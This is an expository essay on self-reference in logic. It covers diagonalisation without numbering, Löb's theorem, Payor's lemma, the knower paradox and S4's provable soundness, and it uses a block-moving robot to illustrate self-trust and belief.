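Gödel assigned a number to every formula because the language of arithmetic can name only numbers. A language that can name pieces of text doesn't need the numbering. Smullyan devised a tiny example, a language that describes a machine that prints strings made of the five symbols ~, P, N, ( and ). The "norm" of a string X is X(X). The sentence P(X) means that the machine will at some point print X, and PN(X) means that it will at some point print the norm of X. Putting ~ in front of either sentence negates it.

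The sentence ~PN(~PN) means that the machine never prints the norm of ~PN, which is ~PN(~PN) itself. If the machine prints only true sentences, it can never print this one, so the sentence is true. If we replace "prints" with "believes", the same argument shows that a robot that is never wrong can never believe this true sentence. The example uses no numbers, variables or quantifiers, and its only operation is writing a string twice with brackets around the second copy.

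Smullyan's machine has no axioms about strings, so it illustrates only the version of the lemma that concerns truth. Grzegorczyk (2005), in *Undecidability without Arithmetization*, proved undecidability without using natural numbers. He worked in a theory of concatenation (joining one string to another) that Alfred Tarski had formalised. Grzegorczyk and Zdanowski (2007), in *Undecidability and Concatenation*, give its five axioms for strings of the letters a and b. Three of them state that a and b are different and that neither consists of two shorter strings. Another states that when we join three strings in order, it does not matter which two we join first.

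The remaining one is the "editor axiom". If two editors each divide the same book into two volumes, either they divide it at the same place, or some passage ends one editor's first volume and begins the other's second.

This theory has a name for every string, formed by joining the names of the string's letters. Grzegorczyk and Zdanowski show that it proves every true sentence stating that some string exists whose parts pass a given finite check. To compare strings, they associate each string with a list of all strings up to that one, shorter strings first. With c as a separator, the list for aa is cacbcaac. One string comes before another if its list is an initial part of the other's list. Using this ordering and a way to write computations as strings, they prove that the theory is essentially undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of it, or of any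 consistent theory obtained by adding axioms. Murwanashyaka (2021) explains in *Weak Essentially Undecidable Theories of Concatenation II* that, for theories whose theorems a computer can list, this is equivalent to essential incompleteness. So adding axioms that a computer can list will not produce a consistent theory that settles every question about strings.

### Programs that use their own code

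Programs can refer to themselves in the same way. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem states that for every computable way f of changing programs, some program behaves exactly like its changed version. This is the form Bailitis gives, which is due to Hartley Rogers. We can treat a program's text as its code and write f(i) for the code of the changed version of program i.

To prove the theorem, let g(x) be the code of a program that first runs program x on x's own code, then treats the output as the code of another program and runs that. We can write down g(x) for any x by simple text editing, even if x never stops when it runs on its own code. Let m be the code of a program that takes x, computes g(x), and then applies f. Let i be g(m). By the definition of g, program i first runs m on m, which yields f(g(m)), or f(i). It then runs program f(i), so programs i and f(i) behave alike.

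To give a program access to its own code, we let f(i) be a program that has the text i built in and can use it in any way we like. For example, f(i) could search through all the proofs in some theory for a proof that program i never stops, and stop if it finds one. The recursion theorem then gives us a program that searches for a proof that it itself never stops, and stops if it finds one. Suppose the theory is consistent and can verify any computation that stops. If the theory proved that the program never stops, the program would find the proof and stop. The theory could then also prove that the program stops, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore no such proof exists, and the program runs forever. The statement that the program never stops is thus true but unprovable in the theory, and it is a fixed point of the same kind as Gödel's sentence.

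In *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, Oberhoff (2024) argues on such grounds that the incompleteness theorems are primarily about computation rather than arithmetic, and nearly eliminates Gödel numbers from their proofs. In *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version*, Valmari (2014) also begins with strings, proving an incompleteness theorem for them before carrying it over to numbers.

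### Why leaving out numerals changes little

A robot's theory can lack numerals without being weaker than a theory with arithmetic. Logicians compare theories in different languages through interpretations. An interpretation of one theory in another translates every sentence of the first into the language of the second, so that every theorem of the first becomes a theorem of the second.

The usual standard of comparison is Robinson arithmetic, or Q. *Mutual Interpretability of Robinson Arithmetic and Adjunctive Set Theory with Extensionality* lists its seven axioms. Three say that zero is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and that every number except zero is a successor. The other four are equations, two for addition and two for multiplication. The 2017 paper contrasts Q with stronger arithmetics that add a principle of induction. Without induction,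 Q cannot prove that x + y always equals y + x, but it can still prove the diagonal lemma.

*On Interpretability in the Theory of Concatenation* (Švejdar, 2009) showed that the theory of concatenation can interpret Q. We can represent the number n by a string of n a's, so that joining two strings adds the numbers. Multiplication is harder, because a weak theory of strings may be unable to prove that every pair of numbers has a string recording the steps of their multiplication, such as three and then six for 3 × 2. Švejdar therefore interpreted a variant of Q in which sums and products need not always exist. Logicians already knew how to interpret Q in that variant.

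Arithmetic can also describe strings. Visser (2024), in *From Numbers to Container Strings*, compares two methods of doing this. Smullyan's method lists the strings of a's and b's by length and then alphabetically, starting with the empty string at 0, and uses each string's position as its code. This is close to ordinary binary notation, but the codes grow quickly, since a string of n a's has the code 2ⁿ − 1.

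The other method, which Jakob Nielsen discovered and Andrei Markov first applied to logic, codes a string as a 2 × 2 matrix of whole numbers. The letter a becomes the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and b becomes the one with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Joining strings becomes matrix multiplication, so ab has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), while ba has (1, 1) and (1, 2). Different strings always get different matrices. A string of n a's has the rows (1, n) and (0, 1), so its code is hardly larger than n. Visser shows that this method works even in a weak arithmetic without induction.

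If the robot's designers remove numerals but let it quote its sentences and join pieces of text, it still has weak arithmetic in another notation. To prevent diagonalisation, they would have to restrict the strings themselves. For example, with only one letter, strings differ only in length, and joining them is just addition. The resulting theory of addition is decidable, so it cannot support the construction.

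The string axioms give us fixed points but not necessarily Löb's other conditions. To establish positive introspection for a provability predicate, a theory has to prove a general statement about all proofs, which usually requires some induction. In epistemic logic, where we assume positive introspection as an axiom, the fixed point may be the only missing condition.

### The pattern behind the constructions

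In 1969 William Lawvere published a theorem that captures what these arguments have in common. He stated it in category theory, but the version for sets is simple. Let A and Y be sets. Suppose we assign each member a of A a function from A to Y, and write a(x) for that function's value at x. If every function from A to Y is assigned to some member of A, then every function f from Y to Y has a fixed point, meaning a y with f(y) = y.

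The proof uses the function that sends each x to f(x(x)). This function goes from A to Y, so it is the function assigned to some member a, and a(x) = f(x(x)) for every x. Taking x to be a gives a(a) = f(a(a)), so a(a) is a fixed point of f. The method is called diagonalisation because, in a table of the values y(x) with a row for each y in A and a column for each x in A, the values x(x) lie on the diagonal.

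Georg Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members follows directly. If Y contains only "yes" and "no", each function from A to Y corresponds to the subset of A whose members it maps to "yes". The function that swaps "yes" and "no" has no fixed point, so no assignment of subsets to the members of A can include every subset. For example, it misses the set of members that do not belong to their own assigned subsets.

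| Construction | x applied to x | Transformation f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | whether x belongs to the subset assigned to x | swap "yes" and "no" | no fixed point, so some subset is missing |
| Diagonal lemma | formula x with its own name substituted | from a sentence B to P(⌜B⌝) | a sentence G with G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) |
| Recursion theorem | program x run on its own code | any computable change to programs | a program that behaves like its changed version |

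The diagonal lemma needs a formula only for the function that sends x to f(x(x)), and provable facts about substitution supply it. The lemma is still not a simple instance of Lawvere's theorem. If we count provably equivalent sentences as the same, f must give equivalent results for equivalent sentences, which a property such as "has fewer than fifty symbols" fails to do. Belief meets this requirement if it satisfies distribution and necessitation, because □B ↔ □C is then a theorem whenever B ↔ C is. Löb sentences therefore fit the pattern of Lawvere's theorem exactly.

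### Incompleteness without a self-referential sentence

By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory with the required fixed points proves True(⌜B⌝) ↔ B for every sentence B. This follows from the diagonal lemma without Löb's argument. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to ¬True(⌜G⌝). If the theory also proved True(⌜G⌝) ↔ G, it would be inconsistent. Applying the lemma to "x is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence.

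Some proofs of Gödel's first theorem never construct such a sentence. Gregory Chaitin based one on Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". That phrase appears to define the number in ten words. Chaitin replaced definitions with programs, as Kritchman and Raz (2010) explain in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a number is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. By Chaitin's theorem, every consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a limit L such that the theory cannot prove of any number that its complexity is greater than L.

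Suppose the theory could prove that some specific number has complexity greater than L. We could then write a program that goes through all proofs in order until it finds one showing this about some number, and outputs that number. The program contains L, which takes about log L bits to write, plus a fixed amount of text. If L is large enough, the program is shorter than L bits, so the number it outputs has complexity below L. The theory can verify this by running the program, so it is inconsistent. Yet most numbers do have high complexity, because there are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits. At least one number from 0 to 2^(L+1) must have complexity greater than L, and the theory cannot prove this about it. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) notes that the program finds the first such number for which a proof turns up, rather than the smallest such number, as in Berry's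 phrase.

Boolos published another incompleteness proof based on Berry's paradox in 1989. It measures the length of formulas that define a number, instead of programs that output it as in Chaitin's proof. Kritchman and Raz point out that neither proof leads directly to the second incompleteness theorem. Gödel's proof produces a particular sentence and shows that it is true if the theory is consistent, so a theory that could prove its own consistency could also prove the sentence. Chaitin's and Boolos's proofs show that some unprovable truth exists without identifying it.

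Kritchman and Raz filled this gap with a second paradox. A teacher announces an exam for next week and adds that the students will not know the day in advance. The exam cannot be on Friday, since the students would know by Thursday evening. The same reasoning then rules out Thursday and each earlier day in turn.

In the proof, the day of the exam becomes m, the number of integers from 0 to 2^(L+1) with complexity greater than L. The theory can prove that m is at least 1 by counting programs. Suppose m is exactly 1. Then every number in the range except one has a program of at most L bits, and the theory can prove this for each of them by running the program. Since it can also prove that m is at least 1, it can prove by elimination that the remaining number has complexity greater than L. Chaitin's theorem rules this out if the theory is consistent. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself,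 so it can prove that if it is consistent, m is at least 2.

Suppose the theory can prove its own consistency. It can then prove outright that m is at least 2. The same argument, starting from 2, proves that m is at least 3, and eventually that m is greater than the number of integers in the range. So a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency.

This proof replaces Gödel's sentence but still needs Löb's conditions. Each round applies necessitation to the previous result about m and uses distribution for the elimination. The theory must also prove that if a number has a short program, then it provably has one, which serves the same purpose as positive introspection. So an agent that can still reason about programs and proofs could not make a proof of its own consistency safe just by refusing to consider Gödel's sentence.

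Whether the proof avoids self-reference is open to dispute. *Elements* (2015) describes it as free of both self-reference and diagonalisation. Bolander's essay, however, counts Berry's paradox as self-referential because the phrase concerns all phrases, including itself, and Chaitin's program similarly searches proofs that may be about its own output. In *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018), Visser wanted to avoid "even the slightest smell" of self-reference. Writing eight years after Kritchman and Raz, he knew of no convincing proof of either Tarski's theorem or the second incompleteness theorem that did so. Henryk Kotlarski had proved a version of Tarski's theorem for a stronger kind of truth predicate, but Visser thought Kotlarski's method might count as diagonalisation.

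Visser instead derived the second incompleteness theorem from Tarski's theorem, without using self-reference in the derivation. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency. Any model of it then contains a description of a second model, built by going through all sentences in order and accepting each one that is consistent with those already accepted. This description includes a definition of truth for the second model. The second model also satisfies Peano arithmetic, so it contains a description of a third.

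The construction depends only on whether certain searches succeed, such as a search for a contradiction. Visser chooses the first model so that as many searches as possible succeed in it. Any search that succeeds in one model also succeeds in the next, and no more can succeed, so the same searches succeed in all the models. The same sentences are therefore true in the second and third models. Since the second model defines truth for the third, it also defines truth for itself, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

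One variant of Visser's proof does not use positive introspection. But he notes that all the theories he studies are strong enough for diagonalisation, so they still contain self-referential sentences, even though those sentences don't appear in this part of the proof.

Löb's theorem can be proved the same way, because Saul Kripke derived it from the second incompleteness theorem in a 1966 talk. Suppose a theory proves □φ → φ but not φ. We can then add ¬φ as an axiom without contradiction. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means the original theory does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the consistency of the enlarged theory, which therefore proves its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem. If we use Kritchman and Raz's proof of that theorem, we reach Löb's theorem without constructing a Löb sentence.

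### What computability alone does not supply

Programs can easily refer to themselves, so it might be possible to derive Löb's theorem from general facts about computation. Dominik Kirst and Benjamin Peters had already proved the first incompleteness theorem this way and checked the proof by computer, and Bailitis investigated whether their approach extends to Löb's theorem. His main assumption is that for every function on the whole numbers, there is an arithmetical formula with which the theory can prove the function's correct value at each particular number. He works in constructive mathematics, where it is consistent to assume that all functions are computable.

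This assumption gives him the diagonal lemma, Tarski's theorem, the first incompleteness theorem and a formula Pr(x) that is provable of exactly the provable sentences. It does not give him Löb's theorem. Andrzej Mostowski added the same kind of extra clause as in Henkin's contrived formula, changing Pr(x) to "Pr(x), and x is not ⌜⊥⌝". If the theory is consistent, the new formula is still provable of exactly the provable sentences, yet the theory can trivially prove that ⊥ is not provable in the new sense. Distribution fails because the provability of ⊥ no longer follows from the provability of φ and of ¬φ.

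Bailitis uses the function that adds one to illustrate the problem. His assumption implies that Peano arithmetic can prove that the formula for this function gives the right value at 0, at 1, and at every other particular number, but not that it can prove the general statement about all x. The diagonal lemma requires only one particular fact about substitution, whereas distribution and positive introspection require the theory to prove general statements about proofs, so they depend on how we define provability. An agent that can describe itself therefore doesn't necessarily meet Löb's conditions. Given those conditions and the diagonal lemma, his proof of Löb's theorem takes about twenty lines of computer-checked code.

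### Self-trust as its own fixed point

The equivalence in GL between a Löb sentence for φ and self-trust about φ takes only a few steps to derive. Let σ be the self-trust statement □φ → φ. Löb's axiom is □σ → □φ. Conversely, φ → σ is a tautology, so necessitation and distribution give □φ → □σ. Hence □σ and □φ are equivalent, and we can replace □φ by □σ in the definition of σ:

σ ↔ (□σ → φ)

So σ is a Löb sentence for φ. An agent that accepts "if I believe that the white block is on the floor, then it is" has accepted a sentence equivalent to "if I believe this sentence, then the white block is on the floor".

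The sentence □φ → φ is also the only Löb sentence for φ, up to equivalence. Let ψ be any sentence with ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The first seven lines of Löb's proof give □ψ → □φ. Since φ implies ψ, we also have □φ → □ψ. Replacing □ψ by □φ in the equivalence for ψ then gives ψ ↔ (□φ → φ). This half of the argument uses distribution, necessitation and positive introspection but not Löb's axiom. So for an agent with those principles, any Löb sentence for φ, including one obtained from the diagonal lemma, is equivalent to the agent's self-trust about φ.

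The other fixed points that de Jongh and Sambin found in GL are easy to compute when p occurs in the formula F(p) only as □p, and never inside a further □. Replacing □p in F(p) with the always-true sentence ⊤, and then substituting the result for p in the original F(p), gives the fixed point.

| Sentence | F(p) | With ⊤ for □p | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's | ¬□p | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| Henkin's | □p | ⊤ | □⊤, which is a theorem |
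| Löb's | □p → φ | φ | □φ → φ |

*Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) studies a logic that is weaker than GL and whose formulas may loop back on themselves. Adding positive introspection to it gives GL in a different notation, and a version of de Jongh and Sambin's method provides half of the translation between the two. Löb's axiom thus has the same effect as self-reference combined with positive introspection.

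### Payor's lemma

A result by James Payor resembles Löb's theorem but needs neither a fixed point nor positive introspection:

If □(□x → x) → x is a theorem, then x is a theorem.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* takes the sentence x to mean "everyone in the group cooperates" and reads □ as "the group verifies". □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The premise is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

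| Line | Theorem | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The premise |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

A possible-worlds argument shows why the lemma needs no further principles. Suppose the premise holds at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) must be false at u, so at some world v accessible from u, □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the premise implies that x is false at some world accessible from v. But □x is true at v, a contradiction. This argument, adapted from a comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, assumes nothing about the accessibility relation, so it applies to S5 and KD45 as well as to GL.

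The lemma does not need a fixed point because its premise is stronger than Löb's. We derive Löb's premise, □x → x, from it in line 4, but we cannot in general derive it from □x → x. How much the lemma adds depends on the logic. In KD45, □(□x → x) is a theorem for every x, so the lemma's premise is equivalent to x and the lemma is trivial. In GL, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes this equivalence as making trust "synonymous with belief". The lemma's premise then reduces to □x → x, and the lemma becomes Löb's theorem.

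Payor's lemma creates no obstacle for an agent that merely trusts itself. An agent in S5 can accept □x → x for every x without the lemma committing it to x, because it has no reason to accept the lemma's premise.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to prove that agents in a group will cooperate, with proofs about a third as long as earlier ones based on Löb's theorem. Each agent cooperates if it can verify that the group is trustworthy in the sense above. If x means that all of them cooperate, then x is equivalent to □(□x → x), which makes x a fixed point. The agents' strategy needs self-reference, even though the proof of the lemma does not, because each agent's decision depends on a statement about what all of them, itself included, will do.

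## Which principles of knowledge and belief contradict each other

An agent without positive introspection can avoid Löb's theorem and believe that it is consistent, but it still cannot accept □φ → φ for every φ. General results about knowledge and belief explain why. Each identifies a few principles that contradict each other once the language contains a knower sentence, κ ↔ ¬□κ. When "the agent knows x" is a predicate K(x), □φ is short for K(⌜φ⌝), and the diagonal lemma supplies a knower sentence in any theory at least as strong as Robinson arithmetic.

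### The knower paradox

Bolander first gives the argument in words. Let S be the sentence "Mr. X does not know S". Suppose Mr. X knows S. Then S is true, because nobody can know a falsehood, so he does not know S. This contradicts the supposition, so Mr. X does not know S. That is exactly S, so S is true. Mr. X can follow this argument as well as we can, and if he does, he knows S, which contradicts our proof that he does not.

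Truths that a particular person cannot know are common and usually harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example "I am a poet but I do not know it". To know this, the speaker would have to know that he is a poet, which would make the second half false. Other people can know it about him. He can prove that he cannot know the sentence, but this does not prove the sentence, since he may not be a poet. But a proof that Mr. X does not know S is also a proof of S.

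David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960, in a paper on the surprise exam puzzle, which Kritchman and Raz later used to prove Gödel's second theorem. Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, explains how self-reference enters that puzzle. Suppose "surprise" means only that the students cannot deduce the date from the fact that there will be an exam that week. They can rule out the last day but no other. To rule out the earlier days, they must use the announcement itself as a premise, so "surprise" has to mean "you cannot deduce the date from this announcement".

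*A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (Ghari 2014) describes a version of the surprise test paradox with only one possible day. The teacher announces that either the students know this announcement to be false, or there will be a test tomorrow and they cannot know that from the announcement. Removing the test leaves only "the students know this announcement to be false". Kaplan and Montague used a sentence of this form, σ ↔ □¬σ. Its negation, ¬σ, is equivalent to ¬□¬σ and is therefore a knower sentence, so we can state their proof in terms of κ.

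### Factivity and necessitation

Montague published a simpler version in 1963. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) lists the assumptions of both the 1960 and 1963 versions. Apart from arithmetic, the 1963 version assumes only factivity for all sentences and necessitation, and the contradiction follows in four steps.

| Step | Theorem | Justification |
|---|---|---|
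| 1 | ¬□κ | By factivity □κ implies κ, and κ implies ¬□κ, so □κ implies its own negation |
| 2 | κ | Step 1, since κ ↔ ¬□κ |
| 3 | □κ | Necessitation, step 2 |
| 4 | ⊥ | Steps 1 and 3 |

Montague's proof needs neither distribution nor positive introspection, because the agent never combines two beliefs or reflects on what it believes. An agent that escapes Löb's theorem by lacking one of those principles is therefore still subject to Montague's. Where Löb's theorem applies, however, it excludes more. It rules out self-trust about every sentence the agent cannot already prove, including ⊥, while Montague's proof uses factivity only for κ. Ghari points out that Tarski's theorem is a special case of Montague's, since truth satisfies both of Montague's assumptions.

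Step 3 applies necessitation to a theorem we proved using factivity. Factivity is true of Peano arithmetic's proofs, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove □κ → κ, so it never proves κ and avoids the contradiction. An agent can be accurate about everything, including κ, but the contradiction arises when it also reasons from the principle that it is accurate.

Kaplan and Montague's version of 1960 has no rule of necessitation. It assumes three things about the agent:

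- What the agent knows is true: □φ → φ.
- The agent knows each instance of this: □(□φ → φ).
- If arithmetic alone suffices to derive ψ from φ, and the agent knows φ, then it knows ψ.

*Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* (Grim 1988) works through the derivation. The first two steps of Montague's argument derive κ from a single instance of factivity, □κ → κ. Because the theory can prove that this derivation exists, and the agent knows □κ → κ, the agent also knows κ (step 3). The second assumption, that the agent knows □κ → κ, would follow from factivity by Montague's necessitation rule, so it would not need to be assumed separately.

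Bolander proves a related version in which the agent knows only the theorems of Robinson arithmetic and can combine what it knows by distribution. He observes that his proof uses the same reasoning twice. First, we reason from factivity about the agent and conclude ¬□κ. Then the agent, which knows that it is factive, reasons the same way and concludes κ, so □κ is also true.

### Belief in one's own factivity

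Because beliefs can be false, a logic of belief can leave out factivity, but Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that the problem remains if the agent *believes* that its beliefs are true. In Bolander's presentation, the agent believes every instance of □φ → φ and every theorem of Robinson arithmetic, and it satisfies distribution, belief consistency and positive introspection.

| Line | Theorem | Justification |
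|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(□κ → κ) | Belief in its own factivity |
| 2 | □(κ → ¬□κ) | Belief in arithmetic, which proves κ ↔ ¬□κ |
| 3 | □¬□κ | Lines 1 and 2, by distribution |
| 4 | □κ | Line 3 and the belief that ¬□κ → κ |
| 5 | □□κ | Positive introspection, line 4 |
| 6 | ⊥ | Belief consistency, lines 3 and 5 |

In the first four lines, the agent carries out the first two steps of Montague's argument within its own reasoning. The derivation does not assume that any of the agent's beliefs are true, so a robot whose faulty camera made it wrong about every block on the floor would reach the same contradiction, provided it trusted itself about κ.

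By line 4 the agent believes κ and believes that it does not believe κ. The agent at world 1 of the infinite chain was in the same position, and its beliefs were odd but not contradictory. Positive introspection adds the belief □κ, which contradicts the belief ¬□κ. If we drop belief consistency, our description of the agent is no longer contradictory, but the agent still believes both □κ and ¬□κ and so, by distribution, believes everything.

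Thomason's theorem is close to Löb's, which implies that an agent that trusts itself about every sentence believes every sentence. Thomason reaches this conclusion with a weaker assumption than necessitation, since his agent has to believe only what arithmetic proves, and not the principles that describe its own reasoning.

### Perfect introspection

Bolander's own theorem does not assume belief in factivity either. His agent believes the theorems of Robinson arithmetic and satisfies distribution, belief consistency, and both positive and negative introspection. An agent with both kinds of introspection has "perfect introspection", meaning that it always knows what it believes, even if its knowledge of the world is incomplete.

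Suppose the robot believes κ. It believes that κ implies ¬□κ, so it believes ¬□κ. By positive introspection it also believes □κ. Belief consistency rules out believing both, so the robot does not believe κ. By negative introspection it then believes ¬□κ. But it also believes that ¬□κ implies κ, so it believes κ, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

These principles are those of KD45, the standard logic of belief, with necessitation restricted to arithmetic. As in KD45, the agent believes every instance of □φ → φ, because it either believes φ or believes ¬□φ, and each of these implies □φ → φ. Bolander's theorem therefore follows from Thomason's.

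With full necessitation, the contradiction does not require negative introspection. Ghari reports a "believer paradox", due to Paul Égré, which assumes distribution, positive introspection, belief consistency and necessitation. The argument begins like Bolander's and reaches ¬□κ. Since ¬□κ is equivalent to κ, necessitation gives □κ, which contradicts ¬□κ. Löb's theorem also leads to a contradiction, because it conflicts with belief consistency.

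Ticks in the table mark the assumptions of each theorem, in addition to arithmetic.

| Principle | Kaplan and Montague, 1960 | Montague, 1963 | Thomason, 1980 | Believer paradox | Bolander, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factivity | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Belief in own factivity | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Knowing what follows by arithmetic from what one knows | ✓ | | | | |
| Believing the theorems of arithmetic | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
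| Necessitation | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Distribution | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Belief consistency | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Positive introspection | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Negative introspection | | | | | ✓ |

Every column contains either factivity or belief consistency, which limit what the agent may believe, along with principles that require it to believe certain things, such as what it can prove. The two kinds of principle conflict over the knower sentence κ, because as soon as the agent is forbidden to believe κ, it has a proof of κ.

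### The striped block

Bolander uses the striped block to answer an objection a designer might raise, that κ is a contrived sentence and no robot moving blocks will ever have a reason to consider it. The robot has no information about the striped block and ought to ask about it.

In a language with a knowledge predicate, the robot can express its ignorance in one sentence, "I know nothing about the striped block":

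∀x(About(x, striped) → ¬K(x))

Bolander defines About(x, y) to hold when the sentence x contains the name y. A computer can check whether a sentence contains a given name, so Robinson arithmetic can express this relation and prove each particular case.

Call the displayed sentence φ, and suppose the robot knows φ. By factivity, φ is true, so the robot knows no sentence that contains the name "striped". But φ contains that name, so the robot does not know φ, which contradicts the supposition.

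The sentence φ is about every sentence that mentions the striped block. Since φ also mentions the block, it refers to itself, though nobody intended this or applied the diagonal lemma. The proof needs only one instance of factivity, and no introspection principle or necessitation. Bolander compares this case to the remark "I know only two things about Malaysia", which seems to be a third thing the speaker knows about Malaysia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates contradicts himself in the same way if he knows that he knows nothing.

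Socrates could merely *believe* that he knows nothing, which is consistent. The robot can do the same if it has separate predicates for knowledge and belief. Now let φ be the statement that the robot has no *beliefs* about the striped block. If the robot believes φ, the contradiction can return even without factivity. The robot believes that φ is about the striped block, so by distribution it believes that it does not believe φ. By positive introspection it also believes that it does believe φ, which violates belief consistency.

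The example is easier to repair than the knower paradox because the contradiction depends on an extra premise, that the robot knows φ, which we can give up. φ was also flawed from the start, since a robot that knows all logical truths knows that the striped block is either on the floor or not, and by Bolander's definition that counts as knowing something about the block. He later replaces the definition. The robot could also make a narrower statement, that for each other block it does not know whether the striped block is on it. This statement is only about knowledge of where blocks are, so it does not apply to itself. But a designer has to notice the problem to make such repairs, and the original sentence looks like an ordinary report of ignorance.

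### Predicates, operators and ideal knowers

Montague blamed the contradiction on treating necessity as a predicate of sentences, as Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine had urged philosophers to do. He concluded that anyone who did so would have to give up nearly all of modal logic. If necessity is an operator, he wrote in a passage quoted by Grim (1993), "perfectly natural model-theoretic interpretations may be found". Hilary Putnam agreed that necessity creates no paradox as long as the necessity symbol □ is a connective like "not". Many researchers in knowledge representation drew the same conclusion about knowledge and belief. According to Bolander, this is why operators remained the usual choice despite their limited expressive power.

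The proofs do not depend on the distinction. Ghari considers ordinary modal logics with an added fixed point for every formula in which the variable occurs only inside □. With these fixed points, every modal logic that has necessitation and factivity is inconsistent, by the same four steps. Every logic with necessitation, distribution, belief consistency and positive introspection is also inconsistent. Adding the fixed points to distribution, necessitation and positive introspection alone gives a consistent logic that proves the same ordinary modal formulas as GL. Montague's operators therefore avoid contradiction only while their language lacks knower sentences.

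In his 1988 paper, Grim draws a broader conclusion than Montague did. The three assumptions of 1960 seem false of any actual person, since nobody knows every consequence of what he knows. Hintikka had defended a similar principle as an idealisation, describing people who follow every consequence of their knowledge. Grim replies that the ideal is incoherent, so an ideal knower is logically impossible. The argument also applies if we read □ as "an omniscient God knows", and he concludes that there can be no omniscient being.

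One could object that the paradox concerns only sentences, whereas people know propositions, the things sentences express. Grim answers by defining a predicate of sentences, "x expresses a known proposition", that satisfies the same three assumptions, so the same proof works. To block this proof, one would have to deny that a single relation of "expressing" covers all sentences, including those that use the word "expresses".

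Bolander keeps the knowledge predicate for its expressive power but does not apply the principles to sentences like κ. Gorbow keeps the principles for all sentences but restates factivity as "whatever the agent knows is true", using a truth predicate that does not always allow a step from "φ is true" to φ. Chow thinks that resolving a paradox usually requires only showing which assumptions are incompatible, not deciding which to reject. A robot's designer has to decide which to reject, because the robot will reason with whatever principles it is given.

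## What a language without quotation can and cannot say about belief

All these contradictions depend on a knower sentence, which the diagonal lemma builds by putting a formula's name inside the formula itself. A designer can prevent this by giving the robot a belief operator but no way to name its own sentences. Propositional S4 and S5 are languages of this kind. Both have □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, and the model with a single reflexive world shows that both are consistent.

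In that model □φ has the same truth value as φ, so we learn little about self-trust from it. An agent that trusts itself makes claims about its own reasoning. We can state such claims about S4's proofs in S4 itself, and all of them are true.

### A logic that correctly proves its own soundness

We can read □φ as "S4 proves φ" and let the letters p, q and so on stand for sentences about blocks. If p is "the white block is on the floor", then □p is false, because S4 is a system of pure logic and does not prove where any block is. But □(p ∨ ¬p) is true. The axiom □φ → φ means "if S4 proves φ, then φ", so S4 has every instance of its own soundness as an axiom. We build a model to check whether these axioms are true.

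1. For every formula that S4 does not prove, there is a model with a reflexive and transitive relation in which the formula is false at some world. Choose one such countermodel for each of these formulas.
2. Put all the countermodels side by side, with no world of one accessible from a world of another.
3. Add a new world r, the root. Make r and all the other worlds accessible from r, and give the letters at r the truth values they have on the real floor.

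The combined relation is still reflexive and transitive, so every theorem of S4 is true at every world, including the root r. Since r is not accessible from the old worlds, adding it does not change which formulas are true in those worlds.

At r, □φ is true exactly when S4 proves φ. If S4 proves φ, then φ is true at every world, so □φ is true at r. If S4 does not prove φ, then φ is false at some world in its countermodel, and that world is accessible from r, so □φ is false at r. The truth values at r are therefore the ones that formulas have when □ means "S4 proves". Every theorem of S4 is true at r, and so is true on this reading. These theorems include every instance of S4's own soundness, as well as its own consistency, ¬□⊥.

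S4 meets all three of Löb's conditions, so Löb's theorem fails there only because S4 lacks Löb sentences. Gödel's 1933 remark that □(□φ → φ) cannot hold generally for provability was about systems that contain arithmetic, and S4 does not contain arithmetic.

The example also works for a robot that has beliefs about blocks. Suppose we add some sentences about blocks to S4 as axioms, allow necessitation for them, and use countermodels in which they are true at every world. The construction still works if the axioms are also true at r, that is, on the real floor. So a robot with an accurate camera can prove, correctly, that each of its conclusions is true if it proves it. A robot with a faulty camera can prove the same self-trust formulas. If it has the false axiom "the white block is on the floor", it still proves "if I prove that the white block is on the floor, then it is", which is false.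 Self-trust is an axiom of S4, so a robot's ability to prove it is no evidence that the robot is reliable.

S5 fails the same test. It proves ¬□p → □¬□p, an instance of negative introspection. If □ means "S5 proves", then ¬□p is true, because S5 does not prove p. But S5 does not prove ¬□p either, because □p is true in any model where p is true at every world. The theorem is therefore false on this reading. S5 also proves that this theorem is true if provable, which is false because the theorem is provable but not true. S4 does not prove p either, but it avoids the error because ¬□p → □¬□p is not one of its theorems.

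### Principles for regular sentences only

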